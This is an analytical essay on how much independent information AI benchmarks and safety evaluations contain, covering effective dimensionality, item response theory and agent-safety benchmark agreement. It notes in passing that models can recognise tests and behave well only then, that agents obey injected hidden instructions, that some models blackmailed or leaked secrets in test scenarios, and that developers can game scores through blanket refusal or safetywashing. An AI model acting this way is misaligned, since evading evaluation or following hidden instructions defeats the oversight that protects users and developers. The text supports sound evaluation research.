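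If an evaluation may not work at all, calibrating it is a more direct remedy than repeating it. Bovens and Hartmann discuss calibration, which means trying an instrument on cases where the answer is already known. In their example, an archaeologist checks a new dating technique on objects that have their dates chiselled into them. Similarly, evaluators can test a danger evaluation on a model already known to have the danger.

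The calculation for methods A and B assumes that inspecting a fault doesn't change it. That holds for signalling code, but a model that recognises a test may behave differently, and this could make very different evaluations miss the same danger. Together, A and B let 9% of faults escape. If they were evaluations looking for two types of dangerous model, and a fifth of the dangerous models of each type recognised every test and behaved well throughout, the share escaping both would rise to 27%. More rounds of A and B would lower that figure, but never below 20%.

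## How many independent scores a public leaderboard contains

Evaluators rarely have a set of models known to be dangerous, but they have large public tables of scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. Two benchmarks may both be needed even if they rank thousands of models in almost the same order.

The Open LLM Leaderboard v2 is a much-studied leaderboard that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, launched in June 2024 and has since archived. Hugging Face's launch announcement, *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again*, describes the leaderboard's six benchmarks. MMLU-Pro has multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, GPQA has PhD-level science questions, and MATH has competition problems for high-school students. MuSR has murder mysteries and other puzzles about a thousand words long, and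 BBH has 23 tasks in arithmetic, logic and language. IFEval checks whether a model follows exact instructions, such as including a particular keyword. Hugging Face rescaled each score so that random guessing earned 0 and a perfect result earned 100, then ranked models by the plain average of the six scores.

None of these is a danger evaluation, but the same arithmetic works for any suite that many models have taken.

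### Effective dimensionality

*BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) measures how many separate signals the six scores contain, using results from 4,576 models. Its measure, effective dimensionality, takes four steps to calculate.

1. Put the scores in a table, with a row for each benchmark and a column for each model.
2. Subtract each benchmark's average from its row. This is called centring, and it removes the fact that some benchmarks are harder than others.
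3. Split the remaining variation into principal components, which are weighted combinations of the benchmarks. The first component is the combination on which the models differ most. Each later one captures as much as possible of what is left and is uncorrelated with those before it. The variances of the components, $\lambda_1$ to $\lambda_6$, are the spectrum.
4. Combine the variances into a single number, the participation ratio:

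$$\mathrm{ED}=\frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

The result is 1 if one component holds all the variance, in which case a model's score on one benchmark determines its scores on the other five. The result is 6 if all six components have the same variance, which requires six uncorrelated benchmarks with equally spread scores. For two benchmarks with equal spread and a correlation of $r$, the formula reduces to $2/(1+r^2)$, so a correlation of 0.5 gives 1.6 and a correlation of 0.96 gives 1.04.

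### One large component and several small ones

The leaderboard's six scores have an effective dimensionality of 1.66. Sha and Zhao describe this as roughly two measurement axes, which is a little generous. The first component holds 75.6% of the variance, so the effective dimensionality would be only 1.71 even if the other five components split the rest equally. The scores mostly reflect one broad difference between better and worse models, plus several much smaller differences.

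BBH and MMLU-Pro are the most similar pair. Their Spearman correlation, which compares the orders in which they rank the models, is 0.96. Hugging Face had already noticed at launch that the two were correlated. Sha and Zhao checked seven subsets of the models, such as a single model family or only the largest models, and the correlation stayed between 0.88 and 0.97.

Removing MMLU-Pro from the suite changes the effective dimensionality by less than 0.02. Removing IFEval changes it by 0.30, more than removing any other benchmark does, because IFEval has the weakest correlations with the rest. Removing IFEval also swaps the order of about 8% of pairs of models, compared with about 3% for MMLU-Pro, although removing MMLU-Pro drops the leader to fourth place.

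Sha and Zhao also drew 10,000 random sets of weights for the six benchmarks. The model that led under equal weights lost first place in 38% of them, and 23 models came first at least once. When the weights were close to equal, the equal-weights leader lost first place 12% of the time. That model ranked 441st on MATH.

If all six benchmarks ranked the models identically, no choice of weights could change the leader. This instability therefore comes from disagreement between benchmarks, though Sha and Zhao present it as a consequence of redundancy. Redundancy instead gives some abilities more weight than anyone intended. BBH and MMLU-Pro together make up a third of the average but rank the models almost identically. Sha and Zhao also searched for the four benchmarks that best reproduce the full ranking, and the winning set includes both of them, presumably because the full ranking counts their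 shared signal twice. So the benchmarks that best reproduce an existing ranking may not be the ones that add the most information, which matters for the selection algorithms discussed later.

### Topic labels and breadth

Sha and Zhao give three examples in which the list of topics a benchmark covers is a poor guide to how broad it is. Designers usually cite such a list to argue that a benchmark is broad.

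The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), which tests whether models can operate software tools, has 20 categories. Their scores fall into seven groups, and the categories for simple calls in Python, Java and JavaScript are nearly the same test. BFCL's effective dimensionality, measured on individual questions, is 1.5. MMLU-Pro covers 14 subjects, from biology to economics, but its subject scores have an effective dimensionality of 1.1, and its mathematics and physics scores correlate at 0.99. BigCodeBench, in contrast, puts 1,140 programming tasks under one label, practical coding, but has an effective dimensionality of 29.

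Experiments on BigCodeBench suggest that varying the topic of the tasks adds little new information. A sample of 100 tasks that all use one software library has an effective dimensionality of about 18, compared with about 19 for a sample spread over seven libraries. Choosing the 100 tasks with the most similar patterns of passes and failures lowers the effective dimensionality to about 10, but that drop is expected almost by definition, since the measure is calculated from those patterns.

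The general claim about labels has weaker support than the individual examples. Across twelve benchmarks with a stated number of categories, Sha and Zhao found no correlation between that number and effective dimensionality (−0.04), but the correlation was 0.96 when they left out BigCodeBench. They say twelve benchmarks are too few to tell whether the two are related. A suite designer can at least check the scores before relying on the labels.

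The count of 29 dimensions for BigCodeBench is also much too high. Whether a model passes a single task depends partly on chance, and the formula counts chance variation as extra small components. Sha and Zhao shuffled the results and found that only 8 or 9 of the real components were larger than chance alone would produce. They then split the models into random halves and compared the components found in each. The first component was similar in both halves and the second somewhat similar, but the later ones were unstable. They estimate that two or three dimensions are reproducible.

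A benchmark's effective dimensionality also depends on the level of detail in the scores used to calculate it. For MMLU-Pro, it is 1.1 when calculated from subject averages and 6.8 when calculated from individual questions, so figures for different benchmarks are comparable only if they were calculated the same way.

### How the figure depends on the models

Effective dimensionality depends on both the benchmarks and the models included. BigCodeBench's falls from 29 to 7 when only 10 models are included instead of 153. The leaderboard's ranges from 1.49 to 2.20 across the seven subsets. When Sha and Zhao sorted the models by strength and looked at 500 at a time, the leaderboard's value was 2.65 among the weakest, 1.40 in the upper middle and 2.52 among the strongest.

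Wang (2026), in *The Evaluation Blind Spot*, applied the same formula to the same 4,576 models and got 1.78 for all of them but 3.94 for the top 10%. Wang also rescaled the benchmarks to have equal spread, which may explain some of the difference from Sha and Zhao's numbers. When a leaderboard ranges from tiny models to very large ones, most of the variation in scores comes from the gap between weak and strong models. Among strong models that gap is smaller, so other differences show up. Danger evaluations are mostly about the strongest models, so the 1.7 for the whole leaderboard is a poor guide to how much those evaluations overlap. A more varied suite also raises the figure, up to a point. Wang got 7.12 for 49 leading models on 31 benchmarks of coding, mathematics, agents, writing and other tasks.

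The choice of models can reverse the sign of a correlation. MATH and MuSR scores correlate at about 0.5 across all 4,576 models, but at −0.64 among 188 better-known ones.

Rescaling has little effect on this leaderboard, but it could matter a great deal for rare dangers. Suppose half of all models pass one test and one in a hundred passes another, unrelated test. Without rescaling, the two tests have an effective dimensionality of only 1.08, because the second test contributes so little variance. A pass on the second test could still be the result that should stop a release.

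### Correlation across models and shared error

Using these correlations to prune a suite of danger evaluations has a more basic problem. Sha and Zhao themselves warn that two questions with matching results may test different abilities that current models happen to have together. For example, knowledge of chemistry and skill at fixing failed experiments might rise together in most models, but a model whose developer had removed chemistry texts from its training data might have the skill without the knowledge.

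Two tests can also agree because both are right. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that social scientists treat agreement between several measures of the same ability, called convergent validity, as a reason to trust those measures.

Suppose half of a group of models are dangerous, and two tests with independent errors each give the right answer 90% of the time for both dangerous and safe models. Both tests are positive for 41% of models, and their results correlate at 0.64. One positive result raises the probability of danger from 0.50 to 0.90, and a second raises it to 0.988. The second positive has the full likelihood ratio of 9 because the results correlate only through both tests detecting danger. An evaluator looking at the correlation alone might wrongly decide that the second test is largely redundant.

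The covariance between two yes-or-no tests can be split to show this. Let $\pi$ be the share of models that are dangerous, $s$ the chance that a test is positive for a dangerous model, and $f$ the chance that it is positive for a safe one. Then

$$\mathrm{Cov}(T_1,T_2)=\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Cov}(T_1,T_2\mid D)\big]+\pi(1-\pi)(s_1-f_1)(s_2-f_2)$$

The term with $D$ is the conditional dependence, the agreement that remains among equally dangerous models. The other term is the agreement that comes from detecting danger. In the example, the conditional dependence is zero and the other term is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.16. Each test has a variance of 0.25, so the correlation is 0.16/0.25 = 0.64. If only 10% of the models were dangerous, the same tests would have a correlation of 0.39.

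Now suppose two much worse tests are each right only 60% of the time, and the second copies the first on 62.5% of models and is a fresh draw on the rest. As before, both tests are positive for 41% of models, and their correlation is 0.64. One positive raises the probability of danger from 0.50 to 0.60, and a second raises it only to 0.62. After a positive on the first test, the second adds an average of 0.006 bits of information about whether the model is dangerous, compared with 0.211 bits for the accurate pair.

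The two pairs would produce identical tables of results, with both positive for 41% of models, both negative for 41%, and disagreement on the other 18%. Both pairs have an effective dimensionality of 1.42. An evaluator could not tell from the tables alone which pair they had. To find out, they would need some models whose danger state they already knew.

Medicine has data of this kind, because doctors can often find out later whether a patient had the disease. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests performed in sequence* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) uses records of 1,309 patients in Oxford who had the same stool test for bowel cancer twice. The first test was positive for 9 of the 10 patients with cancer and 129 of the 1,299 without it. Among the patients who tested positive the first time, the second test was positive for 8 of the 9 with cancer and 63 of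 the 129 without it.

| | Accurate tests, independent errors | Weak tests, shared errors | Stool test done twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between results | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.51 |
| Likelihood ratio of one positive | 9 | 1.5 | 9.1 |
| Likelihood ratio of a second positive | 9 | 1.1 | 1.8 |

The two stool tests correlate less than the accurate pair in the invented example, but a second positive is much weaker evidence of cancer. It raises the probability of cancer from 6.5% to 11%, whereas assuming independent errors would give 39%. There were only ten cancers, but that hardly affects this conclusion. Even if every patient with cancer had tested positive again, the second likelihood ratio would have been only about 2, because almost half of the false alarms occurred again on the second test.

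Veterinary researchers have a direct measure of how much two diagnostic tests share errors. *An Iterative, Frequentist Approach for Latent Class Analysis* scores the dependency between two tests as 1 if they are wrong about exactly the same animals and 0 if their errors coincide only by chance. It notes that tests based on similar principles tend to share more errors. Statistical methods can estimate shared error when nobody knows the true diagnoses, but Fanshawe and colleagues explain that these methods generally need extra assumptions or outside information about the tests, and are most useful when there are many test results. An evaluator who used them on AI models would have to justify those assumptions.

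A low correlation can be as misleading as a high one. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, audited 23 cybersecurity tasks using 10 models. One component explained 95.25% of the variance, which would put the effective dimensionality at no more than about 1.1. But two pairs of tasks that asked for much the same thing ranked the models quite differently, with Kendall rank correlations of 0.29 and 0.24. The disagreement came largely from differences in whether the tasks gave partial credit and whether they accepted alternative names for the right answer. Using both tasks in a pair would have seemed to add new information, even though much of the difference came from how they were scored.

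### Unique and representative benchmarks

*A Statistical Audit of Physical-AI Benchmark Redundancy* (Navasardyan and Davtyan, August 2026), a study of robotics benchmarks, partly separates the reasons why tests agree. Navasardyan and Davtyan collected the scores of 51 models on 12 benchmarks of spatial and physical understanding, and ran 159 of the missing evaluations themselves. The benchmarks correlate at 0.49 on average.

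Two pairs of benchmarks are close substitutes. EmbSpatial and CV-Bench, which ask about the positions of objects in images, correlate at 0.88. RefSpatial-Bench and Where2Place, which ask a model to point to a place in an image, correlate at 0.86. When Navasardyan and Davtyan merged each pair into a single score, 22 of the 51 models moved at least three places in the average ranking. GPT-4o rose nine places because its weak pointing had been counted twice.

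Navasardyan and Davtyan then predicted each benchmark from the other eleven, testing the prediction on a model left out of the calculation. The other benchmarks explain 73% of the variance of Where2Place, but only 38% for BLINK, a test of visual perception, and 32% for RealWorldQA. A benchmark that is hard to predict may contain information that the rest of the suite lacks, or it may be noisy. Navasardyan and Davtyan say that telling these apart would require repeated runs with different prompts and random seeds, which developers do not normally publish.

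Predictable benchmarks can also be useful. MindCube, which tests whether a model can combine several views of a scene, is among the three best predictors for seven of the other eleven benchmarks, and Navasardyan and Davtyan call it a hub. A team that can run only one test might reasonably choose a representative benchmark such as MindCube, but a team that has already run most of the suite would probably learn more from BLINK.

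Navasardyan and Davtyan's audit came closest to measuring conditional dependence when they controlled for general ability. They estimated each model's general ability from nine further benchmarks, which cover skills such as reading documents and answering science questions. They then removed its effect from the twelve robotics benchmarks and recalculated the correlations. The average size of the correlations fell from 0.49 to 0.25, and the number of pairs above 0.5 fell from 34 to 6. The correlation between EmbSpatial and ERQA, a test of planning for robots, fell from 0.73 to 0.20. BLINK and VSI-Bench, a test of spatial reasoning in video, were uncorrelated before the adjustment and correlated at −0.36 after it.

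The two substitute pairs still correlated at about 0.8. Navasardyan and Davtyan conclude that each pair measures the same specific ability. That may be right, but the two pointing benchmarks are the only ones of the twelve that require answers as image coordinates. A model that understood the scene but was bad at writing coordinates would fail both. This possibility is worth taking seriously because Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, found that among tests of reasoning, reading comprehension and refusal, a shared scoring format predicted agreement about twice as strongly as a shared subject.

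Removing general ability is therefore only a partial substitute for knowing which models are dangerous. Two models of equal general ability may differ in whether they can help with a weapon, and an evaluator wants tests that detect this difference to agree. One way to check whether the two pointing benchmarks agree because of their answer format would be to let the models choose between marked locations instead of writing coordinates. If the benchmarks were then much less similar, the format would explain a good part of their original agreement.

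## What AI safety benchmarks share and where they disagree

Safety benchmarks are sets of prompts that test how a model behaves. Many consist of harmful requests, and the score is the share that the model refuses. Researchers have published more than two hundred safety benchmarks, often with similar names and aims, so an evaluator who has already run one needs to know whether another would add new information.

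*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, August 2026) is an unusually large study of the overlap between safety benchmarks. It tested up to 192 language models on eight benchmarks with 5,255 questions and analysed the responses with item response theory, a set of methods from educational testing.

### Item response theory

A plain average counts every question, or item, equally. Item response theory instead estimates properties of each item along with the ability of each test-taker. In the two-parameter version, the probability that model $m$ gives the response the benchmark rewards on item $j$ is

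$$P_j(\theta_m)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a_j(\theta_m-b_j)}}$$

Here $\theta_m$ is the model's ability, which on a safety benchmark means its tendency to give responses scored as safe. The difficulty $b_j$ is the ability at which a model has a 50% chance of giving a safe response, and the discrimination $a_j$ is how sharply the probability rises around that point. For example, if an item has a difficulty of 1 and a discrimination of 2, models with abilities of 0, 1 and 2 respond safely 12%, 50% and 88% of the time. If the discrimination were 0.5, the figures would be 38%, 50% and 62%, and the item would hardly separate the three models.

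Fisher information measures how much one response narrows down a model's ability:

$$I_j(\theta)=a_j^2\,P_j(\theta)\,\big(1-P_j(\theta)\big)$$

An item with discrimination $a_j$ provides the most information, $a_j^2/4$, when the model's ability equals the item's difficulty. An item with a discrimination of 2 and a difficulty of 1 provides 1 unit of information about a model at ability 1, but only 0.42 at ability 0 and about 0.01 at ability −2. An item with a discrimination of 0.5 never provides more than 0.0625, so matching the first item's peak takes at least sixteen of them. The information from separate items adds up, and the standard error of the ability estimate is roughly one divided by the square root of the total.

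This addition is valid only if the items are independent once ability is fixed. Quizzes A and B in the earlier example failed the same condition, with danger in place of ability. The problem is harder to see in item response theory because the method estimates ability from the responses. Anything that makes many items agree, including a fault in the scoring, becomes part of $\theta$. An item with high Fisher information therefore gives information about whatever the benchmark's items have in common, which may or may not be danger.

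The estimates are also less stable than in education, where thousands of people may sit a test. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their models into halves, found the 25 most discriminating items in one half, and checked them in the other. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, those items' estimated discrimination in the second half was only 38% of what it was in the first. Adding statistical assumptions that pull extreme estimates towards typical values raised this to 76%.

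### Three groups among eight benchmarks

Fitting the statistical model to each benchmark separately gave every language model eight ability estimates, one per benchmark. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues then ran a factor analysis on the 134 language models with complete scores, looking for a few underlying quantities that could explain the correlations between these estimates. One factor explained 47% of the variance, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. They chose three, but acknowledge that the data do not clearly favor either two or three.

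| Benchmark | What it tests | How responses are scored | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | Refusing harmful requests | Language-model judge | Refusal strictness |
| SORRY-Bench | Refusing harmful requests | Fine-tuned language model | Refusal strictness |
| Adversarial Humanities Benchmark | Refusing harmful requests | Language-model judge | Refusal strictness |
| OR-Bench-Hard | Answering harmless requests that look harmful | Language-model judge | Refusal strictness, reversed |
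| Do-Not-Answer | Refusing harmful requests | Classifier | Truthfulness |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | Automatic text comparison | Truthfulness |
| AdvBench | Refusing harmful requests | Matching set phrases | Contextual harm |
| Health-ORSC | Handling health questions | Matching set phrases | Contextual harm |

Models' abilities on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench correlate at 0.89, so a model's result on one largely predicts its result on the other. Both correlate negatively with OR-Bench-Hard, between −0.67 and −0.77. A model that refused everything would get a perfect score on HarmBench and zero on OR-Bench-Hard. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues warn that a developer could raise a model's average score across a suite of such benchmarks by making the model refuse more requests of every kind.

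Two benchmarks also overlap when their scores have a strong negative correlation. At −0.7, one score accounts for about half of the variance in the other. Effective dimensionality squares the correlations, so it treats positive and negative ones alike. After running HarmBench, an evaluator who only wants to know whether a model will help with a weapon may learn little from OR-Bench-Hard, but one deciding whether the model's safeguards block too many harmless requests would learn much more.

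The benchmarks' scoring methods match the groups better than their stated subjects do. Five of the benchmarks test refusal of harmful requests, and they are spread across all three groups. All four benchmarks in the refusal group use a large language model to grade responses, and the two in the contextual harm group are the only ones that rely on matching set phrases. The factors may therefore partly reflect how each benchmark grades responses. One way to check would be to regrade the AdvBench responses with HarmBench's judge and see whether AdvBench moves into the refusal group. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues say their factor names summarize the statistical pattern and still need separate validation.

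### Adaptive testing

Since some items are more informative than others, a tester can skip most of them. Adaptive testing starts with a guess at the model's ability and gives the item with the highest Fisher information at that guess. It then updates the estimate from the response and repeats the process with the remaining items until it has given a set number. Stronger models therefore get harder items.

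About ten items chosen this way were enough to estimate a model's full score on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard, with 18% to 34% less error than ten random items. The resulting rankings correlated with the full rankings at 0.92 to 0.94, and the cost of running each benchmark fell by 97% to 99%. The advantage over random selection shrinks quickly as items are added. With 50 items, random selection estimated the score as well or better on five of the eight benchmarks, so a team that can run 50 items may not need the adaptive method.

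Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, cut the number of items by at least 80% on every benchmark where a short test could reproduce the full test's ranking of models at a correlation above 0.90. The largest cut was 99.9%, on AIR-Bench 2024, which left about six of its 5,694 items. Item response theory also separated models on a nearly saturated benchmark, a set of Anthropic's red-team prompts. On those prompts, 67 of 77 models responded safely more than 95% of the time, but their estimated abilities ranged from 1.19 to 6.06.

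Both studies follow Fluid Benchmarking, a method for capability tests that Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*. They estimated item properties from 102 models and tried the method on saved copies of six other models at successive stages of training. Using the method to choose ten items per benchmark, instead of choosing them at random, roughly halved the error in predicting a model's rank on a different benchmark of the same capability. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, it gave better predictions and steadier scores with a fiftieth of the items. Adaptive selection also picked fewer mislabelled questions, with an average of 0.01 per 100 MMLU items, compared with 0.75 for random selection.

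Checking whether a short test predicts results on a second benchmark is a stronger check than whether it reproduces results on the first. Spagliardi and colleagues consider the stronger check ill-posed for safety, because safety benchmarks target different kinds of harm. They and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues instead judge a short test by how closely it matches the full one. Ten well-chosen HarmBench items are therefore a cheaper version of HarmBench that misses what the full benchmark misses, just as a shortened quiz A in the earlier example would still cover only what quiz A covers. The shorter test helps in choosing the next evaluation mainly because it frees money for something like the hands-on test C.

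Adaptive testing also has a drawback when the aim is to detect a rare danger. Suppose models of a certain ability refuse a particular request 99.9% of the time. Even with a discrimination of 2, that item supplies only 0.004 units of information, 1/250 of its maximum, so an adaptive test would almost never use it. Researchers usually remove items that every model passes before fitting the statistical model. This makes sense for ranking current models, but a discarded item could be the most valuable one in the benchmark if a new model, unlike all its predecessors, would answer the request. Hofmann and colleagues describe a related problem with items that none of the original models could answer. These all get the same maximum difficulty, so researchers have to re-estimate the item properties as models improve.

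### Weak agreement under the same label

Safety benchmarks that share a label often agree less than HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which have a correlation of 0.89. In September 2026, Desai and colleagues reported results from 53 models on 56 benchmarks. They analysed 48 of the benchmarks, leaving out those with saturated or unreliable scores, and grouped them by what each is meant to measure. Capability benchmarks in the same group usually ranked the models similarly. Benchmarks of refusal, bias and recognising unsafe content often did not, and many pairs had correlations near or below zero. The main findings held for models released before October 2024 and for later ones.

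Scoring format predicted agreement between benchmarks better than subject did. When Desai and colleagues divided the formats into those graded by a language model and all others, a shared subject no longer predicted greater agreement. One multiple-choice refusal benchmark ranked models more like other multiple-choice benchmarks than like free-response refusal benchmarks. Similarly, the race and gender versions of one bias benchmark agreed with each other more than two different gender-bias benchmarks did.

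BBQ, a widely used bias benchmark, shows that a benchmark's label can mislead readers about what it measures. One of its items describes a man and a woman who both go to the gym, then asks which of them is strong. The right answer is that the passage doesn't say. A model that picks the man may be biased, or it may reason badly. Model rankings by BBQ accuracy correlate more strongly with rankings on reasoning benchmarks than with those on other bias benchmarks.

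Agreement looks even worse for AI agents, models that can use tools and take actions. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, May 2026) compared twelve models on four benchmarks. AgentHarm tests whether an agent will carry out harmful tasks. AgentDojo and InjecAgent test prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. ODCV-Bench tests whether an agent breaks rules to meet a target.

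Li and colleagues used Kendall's W to measure how closely four benchmarks agreed in ranking the eleven models with complete results. W is 1 when all the rankings are identical and averages 0.25 for four random rankings. The benchmarks' W was 0.10, with a p-value of 0.94. Grok 4.20 was the least safe of the eleven on AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench but the safest on AgentDojo.

Disagreement between these benchmarks is weaker evidence of distinct dangers than it seems. Ten of the eleven models had an attack success rate of 0% on InjecAgent, so it only separated one model from the rest. The prompt injection results are also hard to reconcile. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro all had attack success rates of 100% on AgentDojo and 0% on InjecAgent. Li and colleagues suggest that highly capable agents follow every instruction, including hidden ones, but that doesn't explain why the same agents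 resisted every attack on InjecAgent.

Another possible explanation is that the AgentDojo scale is reversed. Li and colleagues calculated attack success as one minus the AgentDojo security score. If a high security score in their data actually recorded a successful attack, the AgentDojo column would rank the models in reverse order. Recalculating W from the published scores, with the usual correction for ties, gives about 0.19. Reversing the AgentDojo column raises it to about 0.56, which random rankings would rarely reach. Li and colleagues checked that models ranked similarly across four of AgentDojo's simulated workspaces, but the rankings would be just as similar if the scale were reversed. The scores alone don't show whether it was, but the near-zero agreement depends heavily on that column.

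### Distinct dangers, noise and invalid tests

A low correlation between two tests may mean that they detect different dangers, that one of them is noisy, or that one consistently measures something irrelevant. Scoring a suite on how uncorrelated its tests are would reward all three equally.

Suppose 20% of models will help with a weapon, and a separate 20%, chosen independently, will obey instructions hidden in a document. The danger hypothesis is that a model has at least one of these faults. An existing test detects willingness to help with a weapon perfectly. An evaluator is considering three further tests, each positive for 20% of models and uncorrelated with the first:

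| Candidate test | Correlation with the existing test | Effective dimensionality of the pair | Bits added after a negative on the existing test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detects obedience to hidden instructions | 0 | 2 | 0.72 |
| Gives a random result | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Detects a harmless formatting habit | 0 | 2 | 0 |

All three candidate evaluations get the highest possible diversity score, but only one is useful. Of the other two, one gives random results and the other measures formatting. Rerunning the evaluations would reveal the first problem but not the second.

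Noise is common in safety benchmarks. If half of the variance in each of two tests comes from noise, the tests will correlate at only 0.5 even when they measure the same tendency. Language-model judges are one source of this noise. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that verdicts changed 13.6% of the time on average when the judge repeated an evaluation with some randomness in its output. Averaging several verdicts reduces this error, but the least stable 28% of questions needed 15 or more.

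Repeating an evaluation does not help if the judge's instructions are flawed. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) found that rewording those instructions could change a safety score by as much as 24 percentage points and reverse the order of some mid-ranked models. The study had no human verdicts to compare with the judge's, so it could not determine which wording was right.

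The correlation between two benchmarks can also change with the number of models tested. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, July 2026) audited four agent-safety benchmarks. One was R-Judge, in which a model reads records of an agent's actions and judges whether they are unsafe. Across 18 models, the ability to recognise harmless records on R-Judge had almost no correlation with safety on AgentHarm (+0.02). Among the first seven models, the correlation was −0.64, which looked like a trade-off between avoiding false alarms and refusing harmful tasks.

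When two rankings are unrelated, their Spearman correlation has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{n-1}$ for $n$ models, which is 0.41 for seven models and 0.24 for 18. Strong correlations in small groups are therefore unsurprising. When Wang and colleagues drew random groups of seven from their 18 models, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. The correlation of +0.02 also does not establish that the two tests are independent, because it ranged from −0.22 to +0.39 depending on which developer's models were left out.

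The same audit found an invalid measure. R-Judge's headline score is F1, which combines the share of unsafe records that a model catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. If a fraction $\pi$ of the records is unsafe, a model that always answers "unsafe" gets

$$F_1=\frac{2\pi}{1+\pi}$$

In R-Judge, 52.7% of the records are unsafe, so labeling every record unsafe earns an F1 score of 0.69. That is higher than the scores of five of the 21 models that gave usable answers, even though all five can tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. An evaluator who added the F1 score to a suite because its results differed from those of other tests might only be adding a measure of how readily models label records unsafe. Balanced accuracy, which averages performance on safe and unsafe records, gives the same strategy 0.5, no better than guessing.

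A different weakness of AgentHarm is that it counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, had the best AgentHarm safety score of the 18 models, perhaps partly because it tried harmful tasks and failed. That score might be good enough for judging whether the model is dangerous today, but it would be a poor guide to what a more capable model with the same tendencies would do.

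An evaluator can support the claim that a test with low correlations detects a distinct danger by checking whether it agrees with a different test of the same danger. Wang and colleagues did this for AgentHarm by giving models forbidden requests wrapped in jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. Across 19 models, safety on AgentHarm correlated at 0.72 with safety on the jailbreak test after adjusting for general knowledge. R-Judge and InjecAgent showed no clear relation to the jailbreak test.

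The result supports the idea that AgentHarm detects a willingness to help with harm that R-Judge and InjecAgent mostly miss. The correlation is very uncertain, with an interval from 0.17 to 0.97 when Wang and colleagues allowed for similarities between models from the same developer. Both tests also used OpenAI graders, which could explain some of the agreement, but using refusal rates graded by a Gemini model instead lowered the correlation only to 0.67.

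Diversity in a benchmark's prompts is weaker evidence that it adds new information than diversity in its scores. Bennion, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Surfacing Semantic Orthogonality Across Model Safety Benchmarks*, sorted the prompts from five safety datasets by meaning and found six clusters. One dataset concentrated on privacy and another on self-harm. These clusters can help a designer find a missing topic, but the study did not run any models on the prompts. A model might refuse requests about weapons and fraud for the same reason, in which case testing the second topic would add little.

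Comparing existing benchmarks with each other cannot reveal a danger that all of them leave out. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 81% test only for risks that the designers had already defined. Even a selection of these benchmarks with perfectly uncorrelated scores would have most of the same gaps.

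### Safety scores that track general capability

Researchers worried about redundancy in safety benchmarks before the item-level studies of 2026. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested whether safety scores simply measured general capability. If they did, a developer could train a bigger model and present its higher score as progress on safety.

Ren and colleagues calculated the first principal component of 26 chat models' scores on a dozen capability benchmarks, which explained about 71% of the variance. This gave each model a single capability score, which they then correlated with its safety scores. The correlation was 0.82 for ETHICS, a test of moral knowledge, and 0.81 for TruthfulQA. About half of the safety benchmarks they examined correlated strongly with capability. Capability scores already account for about two-thirds of the variance in models' ranks on ETHICS,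 so running ETHICS adds fairly little information.

A benchmark also adds little new information when its scores have a strong negative correlation with capability. WMDP is a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Ren and colleagues scored it so that more knowledge counted as less safe, and found correlations of −0.81 to −0.88 with capability. They considered WMDP a poor tool for safetywashing, since making a model more capable lowers its score. But a developer who knows that a model is highly capable can already guess that it will know a lot of hazardous biology. WMDP adds the most information when a model might not fit this pattern, for example because its developer has tried to remove hazardous knowledge.

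Tests of resistance to jailbreaks had weaker correlations with capability, between −0.28 and −0.43. Ren and colleagues cautioned that a low correlation does not show that a benchmark is good. The choice of metric could also greatly change the correlation. When they measured how well models' stated confidence matched their accuracy on MMLU, the Brier score correlated with accuracy at 0.955, but root-mean-square calibration error correlated at only 0.20.

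Later studies confirm that some safety benchmarks track capability, but the relation varies. Desai and colleagues found that benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with one another, though the correlation with capability was negative for privacy and unsafe behaviour. The choice of metric also mattered in Wang and colleagues' study, where balanced accuracy on R-Judge correlated at 0.71 with MMLU scores, but the share of harmless records that a model correctly identified correlated at only 0.16.

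The correlation between general knowledge and safety also shifted when Wang and colleagues added newer models. They measured general knowledge with a combined score on MMLU and GPQA, and tested whether models would blackmail people or leak secrets in fictional scenarios. Among 21 models, those with more knowledge tended to behave worse, with a correlation of −0.44 between knowledge and safety. Among 40 models, the correlation was only −0.16. The correlation between knowledge and safety under jailbreaks rose from 0.08 to 0.34 as the group grew from 21 to 41 models. Both changes could be due to chance, but an evaluator would be unwise to drop a safety test because of a correlation measured on older models.

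Models with similar knowledge differed substantially by developer. After adjusting for knowledge, the developer accounted for about a third of the variation in rank on the blackmail and leaking scenarios, and more than half on the jailbreak test. Those two tests therefore added information missing from the knowledge scores.

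## Choosing benchmarks by algorithm

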